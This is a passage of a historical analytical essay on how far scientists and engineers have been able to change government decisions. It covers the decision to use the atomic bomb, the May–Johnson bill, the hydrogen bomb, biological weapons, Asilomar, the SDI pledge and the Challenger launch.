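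Openness therefore seems to have mattered a good deal, perhaps more than fame or unity. But the war was also over by then, Congress was still undecided, and civilian control was a much smaller request than holding back a new weapon in wartime.

The scientists also objected late. A committee began considering Japanese targets in April 1945. On 1 June, ten days before the Franck Report, the Interim Committee called the final choice of target "essentially a military decision" and favoured using the bomb as soon as possible, according to notes quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘Oppenheimer’, the bomb, and arms control, then and now* (2023). The delay came partly from the scientists' own motives, because fear of a German bomb had given most of them a reason not to ask whether using the bomb was ethical. *Case study* (Smith, 1976), an account of the Chicago laboratory, describes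 researchers turning from military necessity to ethics as Germany's defeat became imminent.

Bohr's failure in 1944 is evidence that acting early did not guarantee success. However, he was asking the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb, not to spare Japanese cities, so his failure is weak evidence of whether an early objection to bombing Japan would have worked. Nobody seems to have raised that objection with Roosevelt in 1944, when the Hyde Park agreement still left the question open, and it might have failed too.

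### Which experts, and on what

Disagreement among the scientists made them easier to ignore, because officials could cite the Scientific Panel against the Chicago majority. Officials also chose the question the Panel answered. Von Hippel points out that the Interim Committee asked the Panel whether a demonstration could be as effective as bombing cities in making Japan surrender. The question did not cover what the Soviet Union would conclude from a surprise attack.

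If the scientists had agreed with one another, they might have forced a longer argument. That alone probably would not have changed the result, since the committee had made its recommendation before the Panel answered.

Officials also thought that physicists were experts only on building the bomb. Byrnes recalled that Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking made an unfavorable impression on me", as Palladium quotes him. *The atomic bomb* (2017) raises the fair question of whether physicists were qualified to advise on strategy. They had no special knowledge of Japan, and most had seen none of the intelligence about its government. But they knew more than the officials did about a future arms race, as Szilard's exchange with Byrnes about Russian uranium shows. The officials separated technical questions from political ones too sharply, because how soon Russia could build a bomb was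 a question of both kinds.

Officials were also willing to take scientists' advice on how to use the bomb. In May 1945 the committee choosing targets met in Oppenheimer's office at Los Alamos, and scientists dominated the meeting. The committee discussed which detonation height would destroy the most housing, and put Kyoto at the top of the target list, partly because it thought the city's educated population would better appreciate the weapon's significance. Stimson refused to allow Kyoto to be bombed. Groves kept trying to restore it to the list, and Stimson took the matter to Truman, who agreed with him.

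Stimson's veto supports Burja and Lerangis's argument better than anything that happened to Szilard. One man with recognised authority saved Kyoto, which both the scientists and the general in charge wanted to bomb. The veto was also a small case of displacement, because Nagasaki was added to the final list when Kyoto was kept off it.

Personal standing mattered, but less than one might expect. The New York Review of Books quotes an army intelligence report that called Szilard, a Jewish refugee, "very pro-German" and advised against employing him on secret work. Groves put him under surveillance. But Bohr had very high standing as a scientist, and Churchill still said he "ought to be confined".

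### What the scientists were asking officials to give up

A demonstration would have used one of very few bombs, given up surprise and risked a public failure. It would also have denied some officials the political advantage over Russia that Byrnes hoped for. Rotblat recalled Groves saying at a dinner party at Los Alamos in 1944 that the project's purpose was now to "subdue" the Soviet Union.

Historians disagree about how much the wish to impress the Soviet Union influenced the decision to use the bomb. Wellerstein (2013), in *The Decision to Use the Bomb*, sets out the main positions. In the traditional account, which follows Stimson, Truman used the bomb to end the war quickly with the fewest deaths. In the revisionist account, associated mainly with Gar Alperovitz, Japan was already prepared to surrender, and the real aim was to impress the Soviet Union. Wellerstein finds the middle position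 of the historian J. Samuel Walker more plausible. Walker holds that the main motive was to win the war and that officials saw power over the Soviets as an added benefit.

On all three accounts, granting the scientists' request would have required officials to give up a lot, and the scientists had almost nothing to offer or withhold in return. The political explanation is incomplete, however, because Bush and Conant already accepted much of the scientists' argument about an arms race, yet both sat on the committee that recommended an attack without warning. People who saw the danger could still think that ending the war came first.

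### Was there a decision to influence?

All these explanations assume that somebody was deciding whether to use the bomb. The best-known account of such a decision is an article published under Stimson's name in *Harper's* in February 1947. History News Network reports that Conant arranged for McGeorge Bundy to ghost-write it to correct public "misunderstandings". The article described a careful process, but it also included Stimson's statement that, between 1941 and 1945, he never heard the President or any other responsible official suggest that America should not use atomic energy in the war.

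Other participants remembered it similarly. *Who decided to drop the bomb* quotes William Clayton, the State Department's representative on the Interim Committee, as saying that whether to drop the bomb "was never voted on or seriously discussed in any meeting". Compton called its use "a foregone conclusion".

In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, a book published in December 2025, Wellerstein goes further and argues that Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb. The evidence is of several kinds:

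- Wellerstein told Thomas, in *Q&A* (2026), that he has found no contemporary evidence that Truman even saw the final strike order. Stimson and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, approved it.
- Truman wrote in his journal at Potsdam that "the target will be a purely military one". Wellerstein takes this as a sincere misunderstanding of what Stimson had told him about sparing Kyoto.
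- A sample announcement that officials gave Truman named "Nagasaki Naval Base" as the target, according to Publishers Weekly's *The Most Awful Responsibility*.
- After Nagasaki, Truman stopped the use of a third bomb because of the civilians it would kill. *Truman Wasn’t The Decider* (2025), a summary by a friend of Wellerstein's, calls this his first decision on atomic weapons.

The historian Peter Kuznick holds Truman responsible. He stresses that Stimson and Groves gave Truman a long briefing on 25 April 1945, in which Stimson warned that atomic bombs might completely destroy modern civilisation. On this view, Truman knew what kind of weapon he was allowing the military to use.

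Two documents that people cite as evidence that Truman decided to use the atomic bomb are weaker than they first appear. American Heritage's *Biggest Decision* quotes his diary for 17 June, where he called the choice between invading Japan and a strategy of "bomb and blockade" his hardest decision so far. That decision was about whether to invade. Not Even Past notes that several historians have seized on Truman's reply, "Release when ready", to a memorandum of 30 July. He was approving the release of a public statement about the bomb, and the strike order had gone out five days earlier.

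Wellerstein's argument depends partly on the absence of documents, but conversations can go unrecorded. He says that the record is imperfect and that he is offering an interpretation. Ross (2026), in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*, calls the treatment of the bombing "rigorously argued". It seems fairly safe to say that officials expected to use the bomb unless somebody stopped them, and that Truman could have done so. According to PROFMEX's *The Atomic Bomb Strike on Hiroshima Nagasaki*, Groves similarly described Truman's part as letting existing plans continue.

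If no debate over using the bomb was due to take place, the scientists had to get someone with authority to interrupt a plan that was already under way. If Wellerstein is right about Truman's misunderstanding, the most useful thing a scientist could have told him was the simple fact that the targets were cities full of civilians. Accepting the Franck Report's argument about international trust would have required much more of him.

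### Where the scientists did have influence

Ord credits the scientists with influencing whether the American project began and what other countries learned about it. Ord's study is the main challenge to the idea that they were powerless.

In 1939 Szilard drafted the letter in which Einstein warned Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The government set up a committee, which provided $6,000 for research. When further money was slow to arrive, Szilard drafted another letter for Einstein, warning that Szilard would publish a paper on how a uranium chain reaction could work. The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* reports that the money soon arrived.

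The project remained small for three years. By Ord's figures, the United States spent about $15 million on it in that time and more than a hundred times as much in the next three years. Palladium attributes the change to the official British report. Ord gives more credit to Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, who flew to America and found that the head of the uranium committee had filed the report away without showing it to the scientists. Oliphant told Lawrence, and the two lobbied for action. Both accounts reduce Szilard's role but still give scientists a large one, since scientists also wrote the report.

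Szilard's campaign to persuade physicists to stop publishing on chain reactions had mixed results. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, in March and April 1939. Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld his finding that graphite works well in a reactor, and in 1940 Louis Turner agreed to delay a paper on what turned out to be a route to plutonium. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and relied on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord thinks Fermi's silence probably helped keep them using heavy water. But he also notes that Soviet scientists published accurate graphite measurements in a prominent journal and the Germans apparently missed them, so they might have missed Fermi's too. The secrecy also alerted Soviet scientists, who inferred that America had a bomb project when well-known names disappeared from the journals.

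Ord credits the scientists with great foresight and some notable successes, "but not obviously creating good effects overall". He thinks racing Germany was reasonable given what the scientists knew, but Germany never came close to building a bomb. Spies passed the scientists' technical work to the Soviet Union, which hastened the arms race the scientists feared. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

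This refutes any general claim that scientists could not affect events, though Szilard influenced events more than he improved them. It does not refute Burja and Lerangis, because physicists who withheld their own papers were the decision-makers, with an undisputed right not to publish.

### Why starting a project is easier to influence than its use

In 1939 officials had no plan for an atomic bomb and no one but the scientists to ask about it. Agreeing to what the scientists wanted cost a few thousand dollars. Szilard could threaten to publish, and only a handful of people could do the research. By the summer of 1945 the government had spent nearly two billion dollars on a project that employed 125,000 people at its peak, and the Army could drop the finished weapon without further help from Chicago. In terms of the bargaining rule *p × C > K*, the government's loss if the scientists stopped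 cooperating (*C*) had fallen almost to nothing, while its loss from conceding to them (*K*) had risen enormously.

Dissent was strongest at the Chicago laboratory, but its scientists had little work left to withhold because they had largely finished their part of the project by 1945. Los Alamos still had to complete the bomb. A collective refusal there that spring might have delayed it, but nobody organised one.

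Starting a project can also require persuading fewer people than restraining its use. An advocate can try one sponsor after another until one agrees, but someone who wants to restrain the project's use may need to persuade everyone with authority over it. If, for illustration, each powerful person had a 20% chance of being persuaded, independently of the others, an advocate who could approach five sponsors would have a 67% chance of persuading at least one (1 − 0.8⁵). Bohr, who needed both Roosevelt and Churchill, would have had a 4% chance (0.2²). Real officials influence one another, so the numbers would differ, but the gap helps explain why mediocre access can be enough to start a project while even excellent access can be too little to control its use.

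Szilard tried to gain a say at the start. In a note sent with Einstein's first letter, he proposed a liaison between the administration and the physicists, and hinted that he should fill the role. Roosevelt's officials appointed a career administrator instead. When Szilard later threatened to publish, he used the threat to get money rather than a role in policy. That was probably his best chance to bargain over the bomb's use, but he had little reason to take it while he believed Germany was ahead.

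### What the case predicts elsewhere

Bohr's case alone shows that fame, access and a good argument do not guarantee influence. But the scientists faced secrecy, a late start, internal disagreement and serious political consequences all at once, so his case doesn't reveal how much each obstacle contributed. Ord calls the bomb something of a natural experiment, since five powers tried to build one. Comparing them helps answer questions about development but not use, because only the United States had a finished bomb during the war.

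The explanations do lead to different expectations about other disputes:

| If the main obstacle was... | ...then elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Lack of authority | Staff who can block a decision succeed, and eminent advisers usually fail |
| A poor model of the institution | Experienced insiders often succeed without formal authority |
| Secrecy | Staff do better when they can talk to colleagues and the press |
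| Lateness | The same objection works better before plans and contracts exist |
| Disagreement | United staff do better, even on secret projects |
| Narrow expert standing | Warnings about technical faults do better than arguments about policy |
| Political cost | Staff succeed when the concession is cheap or they can impose a cost of their own |
| A plan nobody had to approve | Staff do better where someone must give explicit approval |

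One respondent to Langosco favoured the explanation that the atomic scientists' requests conflicted with governments' interests. He or she pointed out that the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree limits on genetic engineering were no more influential than Bohr or Szilard, and suggested that they succeeded because governments' interests were closer to their own. But Asilomar also differed in secrecy, timing and authority, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. A protest that was early, public and nearly unanimous but still failed would be better evidence, because secrecy, lateness and disagreement could not explain the failure. The likelier causes would then be the protesters' lack of authority and the conflict with governments' interests.

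## When have scientists and engineers changed a decision, and when were they overruled?

Six later disputes help to separate the obstacles that the atomic scientists faced together in 1945. Physicists advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949, before anyone knew how to build one. Biologists in the 1970s controlled the experiments that worried them. In 1986 rocket engineers objected to a launch because of a technical fault, a subject on which nobody doubted their expertise. All six cases are famous, so they can't show how often staff succeed.

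### The May–Johnson bill, 1945–46

On 3 October 1945 President Truman urged Congress to pass the War Department's bill on atomic energy. The bill would have given a new commission sole custody of raw materials, plants, technical information and patents, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Military officers could have filled the commission's two most powerful posts in some circumstances. Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge complained that the commission would be "virtually immune from outside criticism or review", because its own security rules could keep its policies secret.

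The scientists' first gain came from a complaint about procedure. Andrew May, the congressman who sponsored the bill, allowed one day of hearings and heard mainly from supporters such as Groves and Bush. Szilard, Harold Urey and the physicist Edward Condon called this a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". Members of Congress needed no technical knowledge to agree. May gave way and held a second day on 18 October, when Szilard testified. TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported that scientists' protests had flooded May's committee, which began to overhaul the bill. Some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

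The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a large union federation, also joined the scientists in backing civilian control. John Snyder, a senior aide to Truman, gave him an analysis of the bill's faults, and Truman withdrew his support. Senator Brien McMahon then secured a special committee, held daily hearings until 20 December and introduced a substitute bill, as Atomic Archive recounts. Condon, a physicist who had protested about the hearings in October, advised McMahon's committee and was teaching senators about the atom by the end of the year.

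Truman publicly endorsed the first bill before the scientists spoke out against it and dropped it afterwards, which supports their claim to have made a difference. The Federation of American Scientists' *Our History* calls the organisation "instrumental" in passing McMahon's bill, a claim it has an interest in making. But The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* also says that the scientists' movement in particular pushed the argument that prevailed, that the first bill gave the military too much power.

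Truman probably had his own reasons to listen to the scientists, who had pointed out that neither the commission nor its administrator would answer to him. He had little to lose by backing a bill that gave him more control, and Congress had not yet committed itself to anything.

The Army regained some influence before Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The Senate added a committee through which the armed services could deal with the new Atomic Energy Commission, and the Act let the President order the commission to hand over weapons. The Act also kept a great deal of secrecy by creating a legal category of "restricted data", which covered most information about atomic weapons and carried penalties up to death for passing it on with intent to harm the United States. The museum's account gives the scientists too much credit for relaxing restrictions on sharing knowledge.

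The government withdrew the May–Johnson bill, and a civilian agency is still in charge of developing American warheads. But the bill that replaced it brought back the secrecy that many scientists feared, so the outcome rates no higher than "withdrawal". Von Hippel writes that the scientists' influence faded as public interest subsided and they went back to research and teaching.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

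The 1946 Act gave scientists a regular way to put their views to the government, which was close to what Szilard had asked for in March 1945. It created a General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, to advise the Atomic Energy Commission. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the Commission asked the committee whether America should make an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". Eight of the committee's nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October.

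An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb gets most of its energy from fusing light ones. The General Advisory Committee (1949) explained that designers hoped to use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, probably with help from tritium, a form that ignites more easily. Deuterium was cheap and designers could keep adding more, so the explosion was limited only by the size of weapon a ship or aircraft could carry. The committee also warned that only building and firing a bomb could show whether a design worked. It put the chance of success within five years at better than even.

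All eight committee members opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced" and that it might become a weapon of genocide. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted America to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect another country's preparations for a test, so the pledge could work without inspectors. Both groups argued that America had enough atomic bombs to retaliate. The committee still supported other work on nuclear weapons, and the same report recommended studies on producing more bomb material and more work on battlefield atomic weapons.

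This advice failed even though it avoided several weaknesses of the 1945 advice. It was official and early, it came from the most eminent people in the field, and everyone at the meeting agreed on the main point.

The committee was overruled partly because the decision went to the President, whom it did not advise directly. The Commission ordinarily decided for itself, after consulting the Defense Department, whether to develop a new type of weapon. Three of the five commissioners opposed the Super, which might have been enough to stop an ordinary weapon. But the Super was so important that the question went to the President. In a report reproduced in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners wrote that the problem "cannot, of course, be finally resolved within the Commission".

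Truman also heard from supporters of the bomb, including the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Senator McMahon, who had championed the scientists' cause in 1946. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence lobbied for it. Robert Gilpin saw this as the first major split among the scientists, according to the summary of his 1962 book in the Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*. Oppenheimer's side hoped that restraint would show America's sincerity about ending the arms race, while Teller's side thought the race was unavoidable until the political quarrel behind it had ended.

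On 31 January 1950 Truman met for a few minutes with the three advisers he had assigned to the question. By the participants' accounts, he asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, heard that they could, and decided to go ahead. The committee had considered that possibility, and its majority had argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one and that atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. Had he followed their advice, Truman would have had to defend this reasoning to Congress a few months after losing the atomic monopoly, when most of the supporting evidence was secret.

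The committee had asked the government to declassify enough information for a public statement. Without a statement, its members could not look for allies as the younger scientists had done in 1945. Refusing to do the work would also have given them little leverage, because Teller and others were eager to do it. This case is graded "no change".

The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952 and the Soviet Union in 1955, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. Oppenheimer had dropped his opposition by then, after Teller's work in 1951 made it clear that the bomb was feasible. He was still questioned about it at his security hearing in 1954, where a lawyer confronted him with the word "never" in the statement he had signed. He conceded that the statement opposed the whole programme and not just a crash effort, according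 to TIME's *The Oppenheimer Case*. He lost his clearance and his career as an adviser. The weapons physicist Herbert York later judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the General Advisory Committee's opposition was basically correct, though it had not stopped the programme.

### Biological weapons, 1969

Lee DuBridge, a physicist who signed the majority statement in 1949, was President Nixon's science adviser twenty years later. In October 1969 he wrote to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, to support a scientific panel's view that America should renounce offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy its stocks. On 25 November Nixon announced that America would do so.

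Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had known Kissinger there, is the scientist most closely linked with this decision. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) says that Meselson had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare, and that he and Kissinger ran into each other at an airport when Kissinger was looking into the subject. Meselson gave Kissinger studies stressing that the weapons were risky and would be of little use to America. One of his main arguments was that America, which already had nuclear weapons, was pioneering a cheap means of mass killing that poorer countries could copy, a concern an official could share without any moral objection to the weapons.

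Declassified documents show how many officials were already moving the same way. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, sets out the sequence:

- On 30 April 1969 Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, recommended a review, because he expected growing criticism of chemical and biological weapons.
- On 28 May Kissinger ordered one.
- By mid-November Laird favoured keeping biological research and testing only for defence and to guard against technological surprise. The State Department's staff advised their own Secretary to support him.
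- On 25 November Nixon signed the decision.

The ambassador to the United Nations also warned Kissinger that an unsettled policy would cause the American delegation considerable difficulties, in a letter listed in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Nixon expected to gain politically. He had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved this, and he thought it would give liberals "something to think about".

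Without Meselson, then, Nixon would probably still have cut the programme, but it is harder to say whether he would have ended it completely. Meselson and other scientists had also spent years building the criticism that Laird wanted to pre-empt, so the documents from 1969 may begin too late to show the scientists' full effect.

Meselson may well have swayed a close decision on toxins, the poisons that living things produce, but officials were already considering whether to give them up. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* gives him more credit, saying that Nixon ended toxin research "because of one man". Nixon's announcement had left toxins undecided. On 18 December 1969, a member of Kissinger's staff set out the options, including a purely defensive programme, and noted that the Joint Chiefs thought only one toxin worth further work. Meselson circulated a paper called "What Policy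 for Toxins?" in January 1970, according to the Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*, and Nixon gave up toxin weapons in February.

A Senate committee revealed in 1975 that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small stock, including 100 grams of anthrax, in breach of Nixon's order. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but secretly ran a huge programme. That programme had started decades earlier, so it does not count as work displaced from the United States. The American programme gets the top grade, "withdrawal that lasted without displacement", although the world did not get rid of biological weapons.

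### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar, 1974–76

Meselson needed a president to agree with him. A few years later, molecular biologists could stop the work themselves.

In the early 1970s researchers learned to join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy the result. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to use DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He put off the experiment after other biologists raised the concern that the DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter in the journal *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and on joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

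The 1974 moratorium was voluntary, but as far as is known everyone observed it, whereas Szilard's campaign in 1939 had failed to stop Joliot-Curie's team from publishing. Several circumstances may explain why biologists complied. No government in 1974 was racing to get the results. The signers included several of the people best able to do the experiments, and they were asking colleagues to wait months, not to give up the field. Biologists also depended on grants and on the good opinion of the signers, so defying the request would have put their funding and standing at risk.

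In February 1975, about 140 scientists from several countries met with lawyers and journalists at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Some participants thought the risks were too speculative to justify any rules. The lawyers warned that an infected laboratory worker could sue. The participants eventually agreed to match precautions to estimated risk. Low-risk experiments could go ahead with ordinary care, while riskier ones needed sealed laboratories, weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, or both. They also agreed that nobody should do the most dangerous experiments yet.

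The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biomedical research, issued binding guidelines for its grant-holders in June 1976. The guidelines did not bind companies using their own money, though many said they would comply. From the late 1970s the agency relaxed the rules in stages as evidence accumulated that the risks were lower than first feared. This case's grade is "delay or narrower use", which is all the scientists had asked for.

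This case has the clearest cause of the six. Hardly anyone outside biology was demanding restrictions in 1974, so outside pressure cannot explain the pause. Outsiders later had more influence and wanted more restrictions. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the higher-risk experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months from the summer of 1976, until a panel of residents recommended letting them go ahead with extra safeguards. Members of Congress proposed laws, but many biologists who had supported the moratorium lobbied against them, and none passed.

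A sceptic could argue, with some justification, that the biologists regulated themselves lightly to stop others from doing it more strictly. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, the subjects on which scientists had the weakest claim to decide alone. But the pause came before any serious threat of legislation, so fear of Congress explains the later politics better than it explains the 1974 letter.

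### The pledge against Strategic Defense Initiative money, 1985–86

A decade later, academic physicists tried a similar refusal against the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that President Ronald Reagan badly wanted. The programme, which critics called Star Wars, followed his call in March 1983 for scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete".

In 1985 physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge neither to seek nor to accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, which they called ill-conceived and dangerous. The programme was still at the research stage. By May 1986, according to the organisers, about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half the professors in the country's twenty leading physics departments. But Edward Teller and many scientists at the weapons laboratories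 supported the programme.

The best-known individual refusal came from David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked for years on programs for Navy aircraft and did not object to military work. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel that had offered him $1,000 a day to advise the Strategic Defense Initiative on the computing it would need. He explained his reasons in a set of short essays, published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

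Parnas argued that nobody could trust the software for missile defence, whichever weapons the system used. Engineers come to trust large programs by using them and correcting the errors they find, but this software would have to work in its first real battle. Nobody could rehearse that battle realistically, the enemy would keep its warheads and decoys secret, and the fighting would be over before a programmer could fix anything. Without a defence it could trust, America would not dare to give up its own missiles. The Soviet Union would still have to plan for the chance that the defence worked, so it would build more missiles.

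The other panel members disagreed with Parnas and carried on. In December 1985 they reported that the computing problem could be solved if the designers made the parts of the system less dependent on central coordination. Parnas may have pushed them to take software more seriously, but that would be a change in procedure at most.

The pledge did not satisfy the bargaining rule *p × C > K* because *C* was tiny. The signers meant what they said, so *p* was close to one, but most of the programme's money went to companies and government laboratories, and plenty of other academics applied for the small university share. Giving way would have meant abandoning the President's favourite defence project, so *K* was large.

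Congress gave the programme much less than Reagan asked for, and nobody deployed the space-based shield. The physicists probably made doubts about feasibility more respectable, but budget deficits, fears for existing arms treaties and the end of the Cold War explain these outcomes at least as well. The programme's budget also grew in the years just after the pledge, so the grade is "no change".

An earlier dispute involved the same profession and the same kind of argument. According to von Hippel, President Johnson overruled his scientists in 1967 and decided to build a missile defence that they said an enemy could easily defeat. The Defense Department then chose to put the nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of large cities. Residents revolted, and members of Congress became interested. An article by the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe gave them the technical case against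 the system. The Senate approved the first two sites only on the Vice President's casting vote, and the Nixon administration decided to bargain the system away. A 1972 treaty and its 1974 protocol limited each superpower to one site.

Johnson's advisers had made much the same case to him in private and lost. The argument became more persuasive once voters had their own reason to oppose the system. In the 1980s, no suburb faced having nuclear warheads based there, and the signers of the pledge never found allies with so direct an interest.

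### The Challenger launch, January 1986

In the Challenger case, the engineers asked for much less, only a launch on a warmer day. Morton Thiokol made the space shuttle's booster rockets in Utah, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed them, and the shuttle took off from the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster, and hot gas had damaged the rings on several flights. The worst leak of soot past a ring had happened in January 1985, during the coldest launch up to then.

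Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's specialists on the seals, warned his managers in writing in July 1985. In a memo that the Online Ethics Center reproduces, he described his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the official inquiry, traces what happened on the eve of the launch (times are Eastern):

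1. On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Cold rubber is stiff and slow to seal. Boisjoly compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.
2. At 8:45 p.m. a teleconference began between Thiokol, Marshall and Kennedy. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the January 1985 flight. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme, supported him.
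3. NASA's managers challenged the recommendation. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled", but also that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it.
4. At about 10:30 Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line. The break lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching, with a sketch of the joint and photographs of the soot, and gave up when they could not get the managers to listen.
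5. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said that they had to make a management decision. He asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, then agreed to recommend the launch.
6. At about 11:00 Kilminster read out the new recommendation. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. At Kennedy, Allan McDonald of Thiokol went on arguing for a delay. NASA's managers told him it was not his concern.
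7. Challenger took off the next morning. A booster joint leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard.

The Commission calls the fifth step a "final management review", though people often describe it as a vote. No engineer below the rank of vice president had a say in it. Boisjoly testified that nobody polled him, and that he accepted management's right to hear an engineer and then decide.

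The outcome of the argument depended on which side had the burden of proof. NASA usually required a contractor to show that its equipment was ready to fly. But that night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not. NASA's managers asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he could not. They also pointed out that a launch at 75°F (24°C) had leaked soot, so temperature could not be the only cause. Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had leaked far more.

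The evidence was so thin that the decision depended on the choice of rule. Suppose, for illustration, that a fair reading of the data had put the chance of a seal failing between 5% and 50%. A rule to launch only if the engineers can show that the risk is below 1% would keep the shuttle on the ground, while a rule to stop only if they can show that failure is more likely than not would allow the launch on the same data.

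Hardy's remark shows that Thiokol had a veto in practice. NASA would have accepted a refusal, even an unwelcome one, so its wish to launch does not fully explain the outcome. But Thiokol's managers held that veto, and the engineers who understood the seals could only advise them. The Commission concluded that the managers changed their position "at the urging of Marshall" and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a large customer. McDonald testified that NASA directed Thiokol to reassess its data, but Mulloy denied this. Mason said NASA's comments made little difference to his own thinking.

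The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years on NASA's documents and disagreed with the Commission about what kind of failure this was. The Commission found that Marshall's managers tended to contain serious problems instead of reporting them, and that they had waived launch restrictions at the expense of safety. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, concluded that the accident came from "mistake, not misconduct". Their differences are fairly specific:

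| Question | Rogers Commission | Vaughan |
|---|---|---|
| What were the waivers? | Restrictions that managers set aside too easily | Signed documents that followed an extra review, as NASA's rules required |
| Who had accepted the O-ring damage before? | Managers, over the doubts of engineers | Managers and engineers together, after each flight |
| Why did senior officials not act? | Marshall did not pass the warnings up | They knew about the damage, but each level of review condensed the analysis until the doubts had gone |

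Vaughan called the underlying process the "normalization of deviance". Engineers found damage, analysed it and judged it an acceptable risk, and the shuttle flew again. Each safe return made the risk easier to accept the next time. By her account, even Boisjoly had accepted the risk before the teleconference, so the engineers were asking managers to abandon a conclusion they had all reached together. The engineers also lacked enough data to persuade NASA's managers, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

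Vaughan is convincing about the waivers, because she found the procedures that the Commission had misunderstood. She is less convincing about Boisjoly's memo when she argues that "catastrophe" was a routine label at NASA, which had assigned the same category to more than 700 shuttle parts. The label was routine, but Boisjoly also wrote that his fear was honest and very real, which engineers do not usually add when they assign a category.

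The disagreement affects what one thinks would have saved the crew. The Commission thought that senior officials would very probably have stopped the launch if they had known all the facts, and the launch director testified that they would have. But people say such things after a disaster, and the conduct of William Lucas, Marshall's director, suggests otherwise. Lucas said he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. Yet when he learned at 5 a.m. that some people at Thiokol had recommended waiting for 53°F, he told no one, because he had also seen Kilminster's signed recommendation to launch. The company's written reversal made the engineers' dissent look resolved.

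The engineers did not change the decision. They acted within hours of learning the forecast, but that was the night before the launch, and they spoke on a telephone call with no outsiders listening.

### Comparing the six

| Case | Who decided | When staff acted | What they could withhold | Outside allies | Did officials already want it? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–Johnson bill, 1945–46 | Congress and the President | Before the law passed | Little | Many, including unions and women's groups | Partly | Withdrawal |
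| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | The President | Before a workable design existed | Little, since others would do the work | Almost none, because of secrecy | No | No change |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | The President | Decades after the programme began | Nothing | Critics of the Vietnam War, diplomats | Largely | Withdrawal that lasted without displacement |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | The scientists, then their funder | Before most of the experiments | The work itself | Few at first | Few had a view | Delay or narrower use |
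| Strategic Defense Initiative, 1985–86 | The President and Congress | During research | Replaceable university work | Some in Congress | No | No change |
| Challenger, 1986 | NASA, on Thiokol's recommendation | The night before | A recommendation that their managers controlled | None | No, but NASA would have accepted a refusal | No change |

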